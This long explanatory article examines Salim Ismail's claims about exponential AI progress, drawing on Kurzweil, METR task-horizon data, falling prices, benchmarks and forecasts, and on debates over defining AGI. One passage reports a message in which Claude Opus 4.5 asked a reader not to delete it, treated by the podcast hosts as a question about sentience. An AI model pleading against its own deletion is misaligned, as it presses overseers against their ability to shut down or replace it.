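# Salim Ismail on accelerating AI progress and AGI timelines

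## Who is Salim Ismail, and what does he take from Ray Kurzweil?

Salim Ismail (born 1965) is an Indian-born Canadian technology strategist, entrepreneur and public speaker. He was the founding executive director of Singularity University, a California company that teaches executives about fast-moving technologies, and is the lead author of the business book *Exponential Organizations* (2014). He also regularly co-hosts *Moonshots*, entrepreneur Peter Diamandis's technology podcast. Ismail argues that artificial intelligence is improving faster than any earlier technology and will remake companies within about a decade. Much of his reasoning comes from Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and author who founded Singularity University with Diamandis and has predicted since 1999 that AI will reach human level by 2029.

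### Career and commercial interest

Ismail holds a degree in theoretical physics and computing from the University of Waterloo in Ontario, according to *Salim Ismail*, a profile by the speaker bureau Speakers Associates. He ran Brickhouse, Yahoo's internal incubator for new products, and co-founded several start-ups, including Angstro, which Google bought in 2010. Kurzweil and Diamandis announced Singularity University in 2009. Ismail worked with them on its faculty, curriculum and first programmes, and became its global ambassador in late 2010. His career has been in business rather than AI research, and his claims about the speed of AI progress rely on other people's measurements.

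*Exponential Organizations*, which Ismail wrote with Michael Malone and Yuri van Geest, applied Kurzweil's ideas to management and promised to explain why new firms were ten times better, faster and cheaper than established ones. Ismail is now co-founder and chairman of OpenExO, a company that trains and coaches businesses in the book's methods. OpenExO's *Our Team* lists Diamandis among the advisers. The company sells a $720-a-month membership that includes a monthly keynote from Ismail. His August 2026 slides, *The Organizational Singularity*, offer ten companies a more intensive programme at $7,500 a month. The title is his name for the point at which AI makes coordinating work almost free and the traditional firm loses its purpose. Ismail therefore earns money when executives believe that change is coming fast, which is a reason to check his figures against independent ones but does not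 make them wrong.

### Three terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks. Researchers haven't agreed on a definition or test for it, and usage varies even within Kurzweil's circle. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical book chapter about Kurzweil, quotes him defining AGI as AI "that exceeds human intelligence", a higher standard than matching it.

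Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so Good reasoned that this machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. He had earlier guessed that a machine able to design its own successors would probably exist by 1978.

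Doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. If a quantity starts at Q₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it is Q₀ × 2^(t/T). A doubling time is only meaningful for a specific quantity, because the price of a calculation, a model's score on an exam and the number of people using the model can all change at different rates in the same year.

### The law of accelerating returns

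Kurzweil starts from the claim that people expect steady progress and so misjudge anything that doubles. Kurzweil's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, compares thirty steps of counting with thirty doublings.

| Step | Adding one each time | Doubling each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,576 |
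| 30 | 30 | 1,073,741,824 |

Half of the final billion arrives in the last step. An observer at step five sees a modest lead and may well conclude that nothing unusual is going on. Kurzweil's historical example is the internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s without the public noticing. Everybody noticed a decade later, when it grew at the same rate from 20 million to 80 million.

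Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) gives the evidence that computing behaves this way. He plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line, the points curved upward. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year.

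The machines on the graph use five successive kinds of hardware: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last of them. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and thought three-dimensional circuits would take over. His own law is the broader claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation of tools helps build the next.

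Kurzweil uses a small model in the essay to show how the feedback would work. V is the computing power that a dollar buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to the power available, dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge and computing power both grow by a constant percentage a year. He then adds a second loop, in which cheaper computing attracts more spending, N, so that dW/dt = c₂NV. If N also grows exponentially, the growth rate keeps rising and the doubling time shrinks.

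The model's acceleration follows from its assumptions. The equations have no term for ideas becoming harder to find as engineers use up the easy ones, and adding one could slow or cancel the growth.

The long-run growth in computing is still impressive. By Kurzweil's count, the computing a dollar buys has risen from 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 to half a trillion, doubling roughly every eighteen months for 85 years. His timing has been less accurate. In 2001 he estimated a human brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second (100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections each, 200 calculations per second per connection) and projected that $1,000 would buy that much around 2023. At half a trillion per dollar, $1,000 buys 5 × 10¹⁴, about a fortieth of the projection, if the two figures count calculations in the same way. That shortfall is only a little over five doublings, or a delay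 of five to eight years at the rates he describes.

Kurzweil expects AI to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and immediately surpass it. He expects the singularity, the point at which people merge with far greater machine intelligence, by 2045. Tiny robots in the brain would connect it to computers elsewhere. He has said that this will multiply human intelligence a millionfold, though *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying a billionfold.

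Kurzweil's record as a forecaster is in dispute. He predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, and one did in 1997. He also predicted in 2009 that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024. In 2010 he scored his own accuracy at 86 percent, but some independent estimates are much lower. A person can accept the curve of computing prices without accepting Kurzweil's dates, which matters when Ismail cites the curve.

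### S-curves and the missing software

No single technology doubles forever. A given way of building computers improves until it meets a physical limit, just as rabbits that reach a new continent multiply until they run short of food. Plotted over time, such growth forms an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then flattens. The lower half of the curve looks almost the same as a true exponential, so forecasters cannot tell from early data where the ceiling is.

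Kurzweil accepts this for each kind of hardware, but he argues that as one S-curve flattens, another begins, and that the overall chain stays exponential. By his count, this had already happened at least four times in computing.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked Kurzweil's argument in an October 2011 essay in *MIT Technology Review*. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes the essay and Kurzweil's reply at length. Allen first argued that the law of accelerating returns only describes past rates of progress, and that such laws "will work until they don't". Kurzweil replied that Allen had confused one kind of hardware with the longer trend. Vacuum tubes did stop shrinking, he argued, but researchers worked harder on a replacement as that limit approached. He also compared his law to thermodynamics, in which nobody can predict the path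 of one gas molecule but the gas as a whole behaves predictably.

The comparison makes the law look better supported than it is. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the statistics of a vast number of similar particles, while Kurzweil has four changes of hardware and a model whose key proportions he assumed. Four successes are decent grounds for expecting a fifth, but they don't establish a law of nature. His attempt to extend the trend back through human history and biological evolution is weaker still. He charts milestones from the first cells to the computer and finds them arriving ever faster, but *Machines of Loving Grace* objects that the chart shows only a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale, not an exponential trend.

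Allen's second objection is stronger because it holds even if hardware keeps improving. Running today's programs faster does not make them intelligent, so someone must also write the software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists the three routes he considered: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating it, or building an equivalent from scratch. Allen thought that science had only begun to understand human cognition and that a "complexity brake" would slow progress further, since each advance would reveal more to understand. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had raised a similar doubt nine years earlier in *The Reality Club* (2002), where he wrote that human-level AI needed fundamental conceptual advances that might take five years or 500.

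Kurzweil conceded in a 2001 essay that brain-scale hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), he complained that Allen had cited only that essay and ignored the arguments in his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. He also argued that the brain must be simpler than it looks, because its design has to fit in the genome. By his estimate, the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information, while the brain has around 100 trillion connections. Most of the wiring must therefore repeat a limited number of patterns, which engineers could learn without copying every neuron.

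Neither man anticipated very well what happened next. Engineers built today's large language models by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without a detailed theory of the brain. That counts against Allen, who thought advanced software required such a theory first. The engineers also didn't scan the brain and copy its design, which Kurzweil had called the most compelling route in a 2001 essay, though he also suggested in that essay training large neural networks to learn from written documents.

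Part of Allen's objection still holds. A graph of calculations per dollar does not show which abilities a given amount of computing will produce, so a forecaster cannot use it alone to predict when human-level AI will arrive and has to measure those abilities directly.

### What Ismail adds

Ismail adopts Kurzweil's curve and feedback, and extends the claim to more technologies. In an interview for Info-Tech Research Group's *The AI Comet Has Struck*, he said that computing has spread into other fields, so that about a dozen technologies are doubling at once for the first time in history. By his figures, drone performance per dollar doubles every nine months, the resolution of brain imaging every year, and solar energy every 22 months, as it has for some 40 years. He gives the general range as 6 to 30 months, although his figure for AI, 8 to 10 weeks, is well below it.

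These figures measure different things. Ismail's drone figure is for price-performance and his brain-imaging figure is for resolution, but he doesn't say what his solar energy figure measures. Doubling every 22 months for forty years would multiply a quantity nearly four millionfold. No solar panel has become four million times cheaper or more efficient, so if the figure is right at all, it must describe something like the amount of solar power installed. Kurzweil gives a doubling time of four years for the energy that people obtain from all renewable sources. Ismail's range is also wide enough to change how a company should respond. Thirty doublings take 15 years at six months each, which would require urgent action, and 75 years at thirty months each, which would leave the problem to the company's future leaders.

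He then says that the intersection of these technologies "adds a whole other multiplier". His examples include flying electric vehicles, which combine drones and computing, and blockchains, which combine cryptography and computing. He also describes a loop in which cheap energy powers AI, which produces new capabilities that make energy cheaper.

Whether combining two technologies speeds up progress depends on how they combine. If a product's value is drone performance multiplied by solar output, the growth rates add, and on Ismail's figures the value would double about every six and a half months, faster than either technology alone. But many products are only as good as their weakest component. If the solar supply limits the drone, the combination doubles only every 22 months, the slower of the two rates, however fast the drone improves. Regulation or a shortage of trained staff can slow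 it further. Ismail gives examples of the multiplier but doesn't measure it.

His example from space travel is similarly loose. He says a space shuttle launch cost $600 million, reusable rockets cut that to $60 million, and the company Relativity Space is about to offer launches for $6 million, a hundredfold drop overall. The $6 million price was still a forecast when he said this, and the price per launch doesn't account for how much each rocket can carry.

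The idea that technologies reinforce one another also predates Ismail. In 2001 Kurzweil was already plotting DNA sequencing, computer memory, communications and miniaturisation alongside computing, and he expected the singularity to come from "manifold intertwined technological revolutions". This is hard to reconcile with Ismail's claim that simultaneous doubling is unprecedented.

Ismail's more distinctive point is about who can use the technology. Advanced tools used to be so expensive that only governments and large corporate laboratories could develop products with them. Now, he says, a customer who spends $20 a month on AI gets basically the same thing as one who spends a million. He uses a theory about computer prices to advise chief executives that, if the tools are cheap, a large company's budget no longer protects it from a small rival.

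## Is AI really doubling every 8 to 10 weeks?

In the interview that Info-Tech Research Group published on April 6, 2026, Ismail said that AI is "doubling every 8 to 10 weeks". He called it "maybe the fastest moving technology we've ever seen". He didn't say what is doubling or where the figure comes from.

Something that doubles every ten weeks grows 37-fold in a year (5.2 doublings) and about 1,350-fold in two years. If it doubles every eight weeks, it grows 91-fold in a year (6.5 doublings) and about 8,200-fold in two. The shortest doubling time in the range Ismail gave for his dozen technologies was six months, which gives only fourfold growth a year.

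A similar figure was already circulating. According to a slide that the AI researcher Andrew Ng showed Stanford students in autumn 2025, the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, but "for AI coding, the doubling time is ~70 days". Seventy days is ten weeks, the slow end of Ismail's range. Ismail may have picked up this number and dropped the restriction to coding, or the match may be a coincidence.

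### The length of tasks

The seven-month figure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures an AI's time horizon, the length of task that the AI completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks of many steps by using software tools, then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

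p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The horizon describes a task's difficulty, and agents usually finish much faster than people. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a result a computer can check. The people who set the times have no background in the project, much like a new hire, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do an experienced employee's daily work. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judges the whole result instead of scoring it automatically.

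In January 2026, METR (2026) published three doubling times for the horizon, each covering a different set of models. The horizon had doubled every 196 days (28 weeks) since 2019, every 131 days (19 weeks) among models released since 2023, and every 89 days (13 weeks) among those released since 2024. Even the fastest rate gives 17-fold growth a year, less than half of what Ismail's slower rate, doubling every 10 weeks, would give.

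The estimates depend on the choice of tasks. METR had just enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and on the old collection the doubling time would have been 109 days instead of 89. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which is not enough to bring it down from 89 days to 70 (10 weeks).

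One jump was as fast as Ismail says, though two releases are too few to establish a trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published a month before Ismail's interview, Ajeya Cotra (2026) noted that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve. That is a doubling roughly every nine weeks. But the 95% confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is consistent with anything from almost no change to a doubling every three weeks.

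If the horizon had kept doubling at Ismail's rate from twelve hours in February 2026, it would have reached about 240 to 500 hours by early December, or six to twelve working weeks. At METR's 131-day rate, it would have reached about 60 hours. METR could not have distinguished between the two rates with its existing tasks, because it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress was still exponential on some tasks but weaker where the work required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

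The pace may also have picked up since the interview. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If growth in task length sped up by the same factor, doubling times of 13 to 19 weeks would shrink to between six and nine. Ismail's figure would then be plausible for one company's models on tasks with checkable answers. But this extrapolates from a broader measure of capability, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

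Data from inside AI companies are less favourable to Ismail. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with the work described in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). For the same models and an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's own work. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Some real research tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would lower the internal figures. Still, Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours on this work, when METR's tests had already put the best models above 16 hours.

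### Prices and computing power

Ismail's figure fits prices better than it fits task length. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell about 13-fold a year, halving about every 14 weeks. Roodman and Bye work with Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress.

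The price of achieving a given score falls fastest when AI first reaches it, at a rate of 75-fold a year, or halving about every eight weeks. Two years later, it is falling 4.7-fold a year and takes 23 weeks to halve. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up. In one of their examples, answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. That 725-fold drop also means the price halved about every eight weeks.

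Other estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of about threefold on one mathematics test and 24-fold on another. An earlier Epoch analysis found that the price per token (the fragment of text AI companies bill by) fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. A 1,000-fold yearly fall is a halving every five weeks, which is faster than Ismail's claim. But a newer model may use more tokens to answer the same question, so the price per token can fall faster than the price per answer.

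The resources behind AI are growing more slowly than a doubling every 8 to 10 weeks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model to a given ability about sixfold a year, or by half every 20 weeks. By Epoch AI's count, the amount of new AI computing capacity added worldwide doubles every nine months. Capacity for running AI agents grew faster, 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, because newer chips are better suited to that job.

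| Quantity | Change in a year | Time to double or halve | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | 37 to 91 times | 8 to 10 weeks | Ismail |
| Price of a newly reached test score | 75 times | 8 weeks | Roodman and Bye |
| Time horizon, models since 2024 | 17 times | 13 weeks | METR |
| Price of a given test score, on average | 13 times | 14 weeks | Roodman and Bye |
| Time horizon, models since 2023 | 7 times | 19 weeks | METR |
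| Computing needed to train to a given ability | 6 times | 20 weeks | Ho and colleagues |
| Capacity for running agents | 4.6 times | 24 weeks | Epoch AI |
| Time horizon since 2019 | 3.6 times | 28 weeks | METR |
| New computing capacity | 2.5 times | 39 weeks | Epoch AI |

### Why these are not doublings of intelligence

If the price of running a model halves, a company can run it for half the money or run twice as many copies, but the model still can't solve problems it couldn't solve before. Longer task horizons reflect new abilities, but they can arrive while the best model is becoming more expensive to use. Doubling the computing power behind a model does not guarantee that it can handle tasks twice as long.

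The rates also overlap, because better algorithms are one reason that prices fall. Multiplying the 13-fold fall in price by the sixfold gain in training efficiency gives 78, which is within Ismail's range, but counts many of the same improvements twice.

Even a single measure can give very different results under different conditions. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tests on 43 sets of questions that models had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. The best models' time horizon had doubled roughly once a year since 2019, reaching about three minutes for models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

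Nobody has a unit of intelligence that would settle which rate is right. Epoch AI combines many test results into a Capabilities Index, whose top score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when it was about 137. At that rate the score would take almost ten years to double, but this isn't a doubling time for AI's ability, because the index has no natural zero. A score of 140 doesn't mean twice the ability of 70, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.

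The evidence supports Ismail's general claim that AI is improving fast. Several measures show exponential improvement, and Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of AI is falling four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and six times as fast as that of computing. The evidence for his specific figure of 8 to 10 weeks is much weaker. It matches how quickly the price of a new ability falls at first, as well as a few short or narrow comparisons, but an executive who applied it to AI as a whole would expect far more growth than most measurements show.

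### Does $20 buy the same AI as a million dollars?

Ismail's claim that a customer gets basically the same AI for $20 a month as for a million dollars is closer to the truth for last year's abilities than for the newest ones. In a review of its 2025 findings, Epoch AI reported that the best freely downloadable models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less on several tests. A small firm can therefore get the leading models' abilities soon after they first appear.

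Falling prices also help, but a million dollars is 50,000 times $20. A price that falls 13-fold a year takes a little over four years to drop that far, and longer if the decline slows with age, as Roodman and Bye found. Epoch AI gives a hypothetical example of an AI that can first copy a complex piece of economic software for $50,000. If costs then fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two, so a rich company can have the software two years before a company that can only pay $500.

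Meanwhile, the most advanced work is becoming more expensive. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the leading models rises 3- to 18-fold a year. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day, about 35,000 times the daily cost of a $20 monthly subscription.

Some of that money buys more attempts. If an agent has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.9^k, or 88% for twenty attempts. The customer also needs a reliable way to recognise the right answer, such as a program that tests code.

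Retrying a task doesn't always help, though. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help only with the mixed group, so even unlimited retries would leave about a third of the tasks unsolved. A large company's money still gives it some advantage over a small rival, especially on difficult work with checkable results, but it cannot make up for every ability the model lacks.

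Some models are not for sale to the public. METR (2026) had assessed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 by September 23, 2026, nearly seven weeks before it published its summary on November 9. It judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. During a period like this, a developer can use a better model in its own work than its ordinary customers can buy at any price.

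## Does Ismail say that AGI is near?

Ismail is not known to have predicted a date for AGI. He has complained on *Moonshots* since at least February 2024 that nobody can define the term, and the AGI dates mentioned on the podcast come from other people. He says the singularity is already here, but he has used the word to mean that technology is changing faster than people can absorb. That is a much weaker claim than Kurzweil's prediction that humans will merge with machines in 2045.

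### What he has said since 2024

In a February 2024 episode, Ismail objected that nobody can define intelligence or explain what it would mean for AI to overtake people, according to *AI Deep Fakes, AGI, Sam Altman & the Latest in Tech*, a summary by the company Ray Data Co. He argued that IQ tests measure only two of about twelve facets of intelligence. Yet he also said in the same episode that AI had hit a singularity, because the speed of change "is faster than our ability to process it".

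That claim is hard to test because Ismail doesn't measure either the change or people's ability to process it. The claim also doesn't depend on AI being close to human level. In *Future Shock* (1970), the American writer Alvin Toffler made a similar complaint about the pace of change.

Ismail came closest to giving a timeline in February 2025, when he appeared with Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive. RDCO's *AGI Is Here You Just Don’t Realize It Yet* (2025) attributes the claim in the episode's title to Gawdat. Ismail was more cautious and expected mainstream transformation to take about ten years. He cited the novelist William Gibson's remark that the future is already here but unevenly distributed, and pointed to driverless cars, which worked long before most people could ride in one. His estimate, which runs to about 2035, is therefore about how long society takes to adopt AI, and is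 compatible with AGI arriving in 2026, in 2034 or not at all.

By October 2025 he had gone further on the singularity. In RDCO's *The Singularity Is Here* (2025), all four hosts agree that they are living inside it. Ismail said he had been "resisting this idea" but had now entered the "reality distortion field" of his co-host Alexander Wissner-Gross, a computer scientist. Since Ismail had already declared a singularity twenty months earlier, he presumably meant something stronger this time. In Wissner-Gross's version, the singularity looks like a vertical wall to someone in 1900 but feels smooth to people inside it. RDCO points out that nothing could disprove this, since even life feeling normal would fit the theory.

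Ismail repeated his complaint about AGI to an audience in Malibu later that month. "I really hate this conversation," he said in Moonshots (2025). He had counted 14 definitions of AGI and knew of no test for it. He said that an IQ test measures how fast someone thinks and how well they match concepts between frameworks, but not emotional, spatial, linguistic or musical intelligence. IQ tests cover more than he said, since they usually include vocabulary and spatial puzzles, but they don't measure the emotional judgment that he said people often bring to business decisions.

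Several related claims are easy to mistake for his. The same episode features the computer scientist Aleksander Madry's prediction that AGI could arrive by 2026, and Diamandis then declared that AGI was already here. Ismail was also a guest on a December 2025 episode with a new AGI timeline in its title, but RDCO's *New AGI Timeline, AI Could Automate 57% of US Jobs* (2025) lists no AGI date from him among its notable claims. In February 2026 the hosts discussed an article in *Nature* arguing that AI had reached human-level intelligence. One speaker doubted it and asked for a definition, which sounds like Ismail, but the automatic summary of Moonshots' *OpenClaw Debate* doesn't name the speaker.

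### Five kinds of intelligence

Ismail made a fuller argument in Moonshots' *The 2026 Timeline* (2026), which came out on January 9, 2026. He began with the reason for the term. Almost all earlier AI was narrow, such as the software that detects credit card fraud, and people started talking about AGI to describe something broader. He then divided intelligence into five branches:

- finding patterns in huge amounts of data, as machine learning does
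- collective intelligence, which appears when many people or signals combine
- evolution
- movement in the physical world
- awareness and consciousness

The transcript identifies speakers only by letter, but RDCO (2026) also credits the five branches to Ismail. The transcript also puts his letter on the claim that AI is already better than people at every task, but that label is probably a mistake, because the claim comes at the end of a clip of Gawdat.

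Ismail illustrated the fourth branch with the sea squirt, which swims as a larva, then attaches itself to a rock and eats its own brain, or more exactly, digests much of its larval nervous system and keeps a simpler one. Trees and grass don't need to move around and have no brain in the usual sense. He concluded that human brains developed almost entirely to help people move through a changing environment. If he is right, a model that has learned mainly from text could pass every written exam and still lack much of what human brains developed to do.

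He then borrowed a thought experiment from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Suppose one person is the world's best artist, another the best marine biologist and a third the best accountant. No one person can master all three fields, but an AI could, and it might find useful connections that the specialists would miss. Ismail concluded that AGI is "completely complementary" to human intelligence. He thinks it adds a separate layer and that people are wrong to equate the two.

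The five branches help explain why people disagree about AGI, but they don't show that it can't be defined. Fortune (2025) names the physicist Mark Gubrud as one of the first to use the term, in 1997. He meant AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed and can do industrial or military work that would otherwise need human intelligence. The AI researchers Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss popularised the term in the early 2000s. Voss says they meant AI that could learn to do any "cognitive task" as dependably as a capable person. On a World Economic Forum podcast, Benjamin Larsen described AGI as a system that can learn and apply knowledge across a range of tasks comparable to a person's.

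All of these definitions concern what a system can do, and none requires consciousness, so the lack of a test for consciousness doesn't prevent anyone from testing for AGI. Evolution doesn't belong on the list either, because it is a process that produces abilities. The definitions do differ on physical movement. Voss's "cognitive task" excludes plumbing, while Gawdat's definition, being better than people at every task they can perform, includes it. On a point of detail, Fortune asks who decides which humans count as competent.

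Hoffman's example fits poorly with Ismail's doubts, because an AI that matched the world's best artist, marine biologist and accountant would already meet much of Voss's definition. The word "complementary" is also ambiguous. Ismail means that AI works differently from a mind, but economists call two things complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable. An AI that works differently from a mind could either help workers or replace them. Pocket calculators work nothing like a brain, but they still replaced people who did sums for a living.

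Ismail is inconsistent about consciousness too. When Diamandis read out a message in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 asked a reader not to delete it, Ismail called the message simulation and said he didn't believe it was sentience. Wissner-Gross took the plea seriously, and Ismail asked him for falsifiable evidence. A few minutes later, Ismail said that a sufficiently complex AI could become conscious and that nobody has a test for consciousness. Without a test, he has no firm basis for ruling out that Claude is conscious.

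### Do benchmarks answer the question?

Wissner-Gross agreed in the January episode that AGI no longer had a fixed meaning, and called it a "Rorschach test". He joked that the killer AI of the *Terminator* films could hasten its own creation by sending robots back in time to start arguments about the definition, since AI would advance while everyone was distracted. He proposed using benchmarks instead, which are standard tests that measure what a system can do.

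The ARC-AGI tests are a good test of that reply. They use puzzles that people can solve without specialist knowledge but have been hard for AI. In February 2025 Gawdat cited the score of OpenAI's o3 model on the first version as evidence that AGI had effectively arrived. Three months later, *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported that o3 scored 3% on the second version. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on that version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests.

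Models' scores also rose on the third version, and faster. When the foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored below 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

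These scores are far more informative than an argument about whether AGI is here. They show that within eight months AI learned to solve a kind of problem it couldn't solve before. But they don't settle the argument, because researchers design each new version of the test around what current models can't do. A low score proves that AI still lacks some ability that people have, but even after it gains that ability and scores high, it may lack others. The thirty-point difference between Astra's two results also shows that even an exact score depends on choices about the test.

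Scores have also risen on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI so difficult that most people would score nothing. The best score on its hardest tier was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the best models. In October 2025 Wissner-Gross had seen a "clear line of sight to solving all of math", and the result is strong evidence that he was right about the direction. He also expected physics, chemistry and biology to be solved in turn, but those sciences often need experiments, which a mathematics test can't measure.

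Benchmarks cover messy work less well. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who reviewed the evidence for faster AI progress in 2026, found it less decisive than it first looked, partly because models still struggled with complex real-world tasks. In a clip that Diamandis played in January, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said that Claude could write code about as well as many of the company's developers but still couldn't do a lot of things that people can. She thought the concept of AGI might be outdated. She, Ismail and Wissner-Gross largely agree that a single label hides too much when a system is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others.

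Wissner-Gross doesn't always follow his own advice, though. He says that general intelligence arrived long ago and, according to Diamandis, dates it to at least five years before October 2025. That claim depends on his judgment of what counts as general intelligence, which benchmarks can't settle.

### Forecasts that name a milestone

Vague terms make forecasts misleading because people who expect the same future can appear to disagree. For example, two people might both think there is a 90% chance that AI will pass every professional exam by 2030 and a 20% chance that robots will be able to do every manual job by then. If one defines AGI by exams and the other by manual jobs, the first will say that AGI by 2030 is 90% likely and the second will say 20%.

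Forecasters can avoid this by naming an event instead. A forecast on the blog Astral Codex Ten defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance by 2027. One commenter wanted to bet against the author's expectations, but first asked what "knowledge work" means and whether jobs that don't exist yet would count. The bet was about when AI would be doing half of such jobs, which could happen years after it became able to do them. Ismail draws the same distinction between ability and adoption.

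AGI can also be defined by a financial milestone. A speaker on Moonshots recalled that OpenAI and Microsoft had defined it as something like $100 billion in "either earnings or revenue". Accountants can check either figure, though neither measures what the AI can do. The choice between them could move the date by years, because a company can have $100 billion in revenue and make no profit.

Naming a milestone still leaves some ambiguities, but they are smaller, and people can settle them before they bet. Ismail is right that "AGI by 2026" means little on its own, but it doesn't follow that nobody can forecast AI.

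The forecasts circulating in 2026 use several milestones. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, gives his own forecast in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Forecasts from Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, two researchers who debated each other in November, appear in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the forecast from OpenAI's chief executive. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events).

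| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Superintelligence | 2027 |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Altman | AI surpasses human intelligence | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| Superforecasters | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (median) |
| Experts | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median) |

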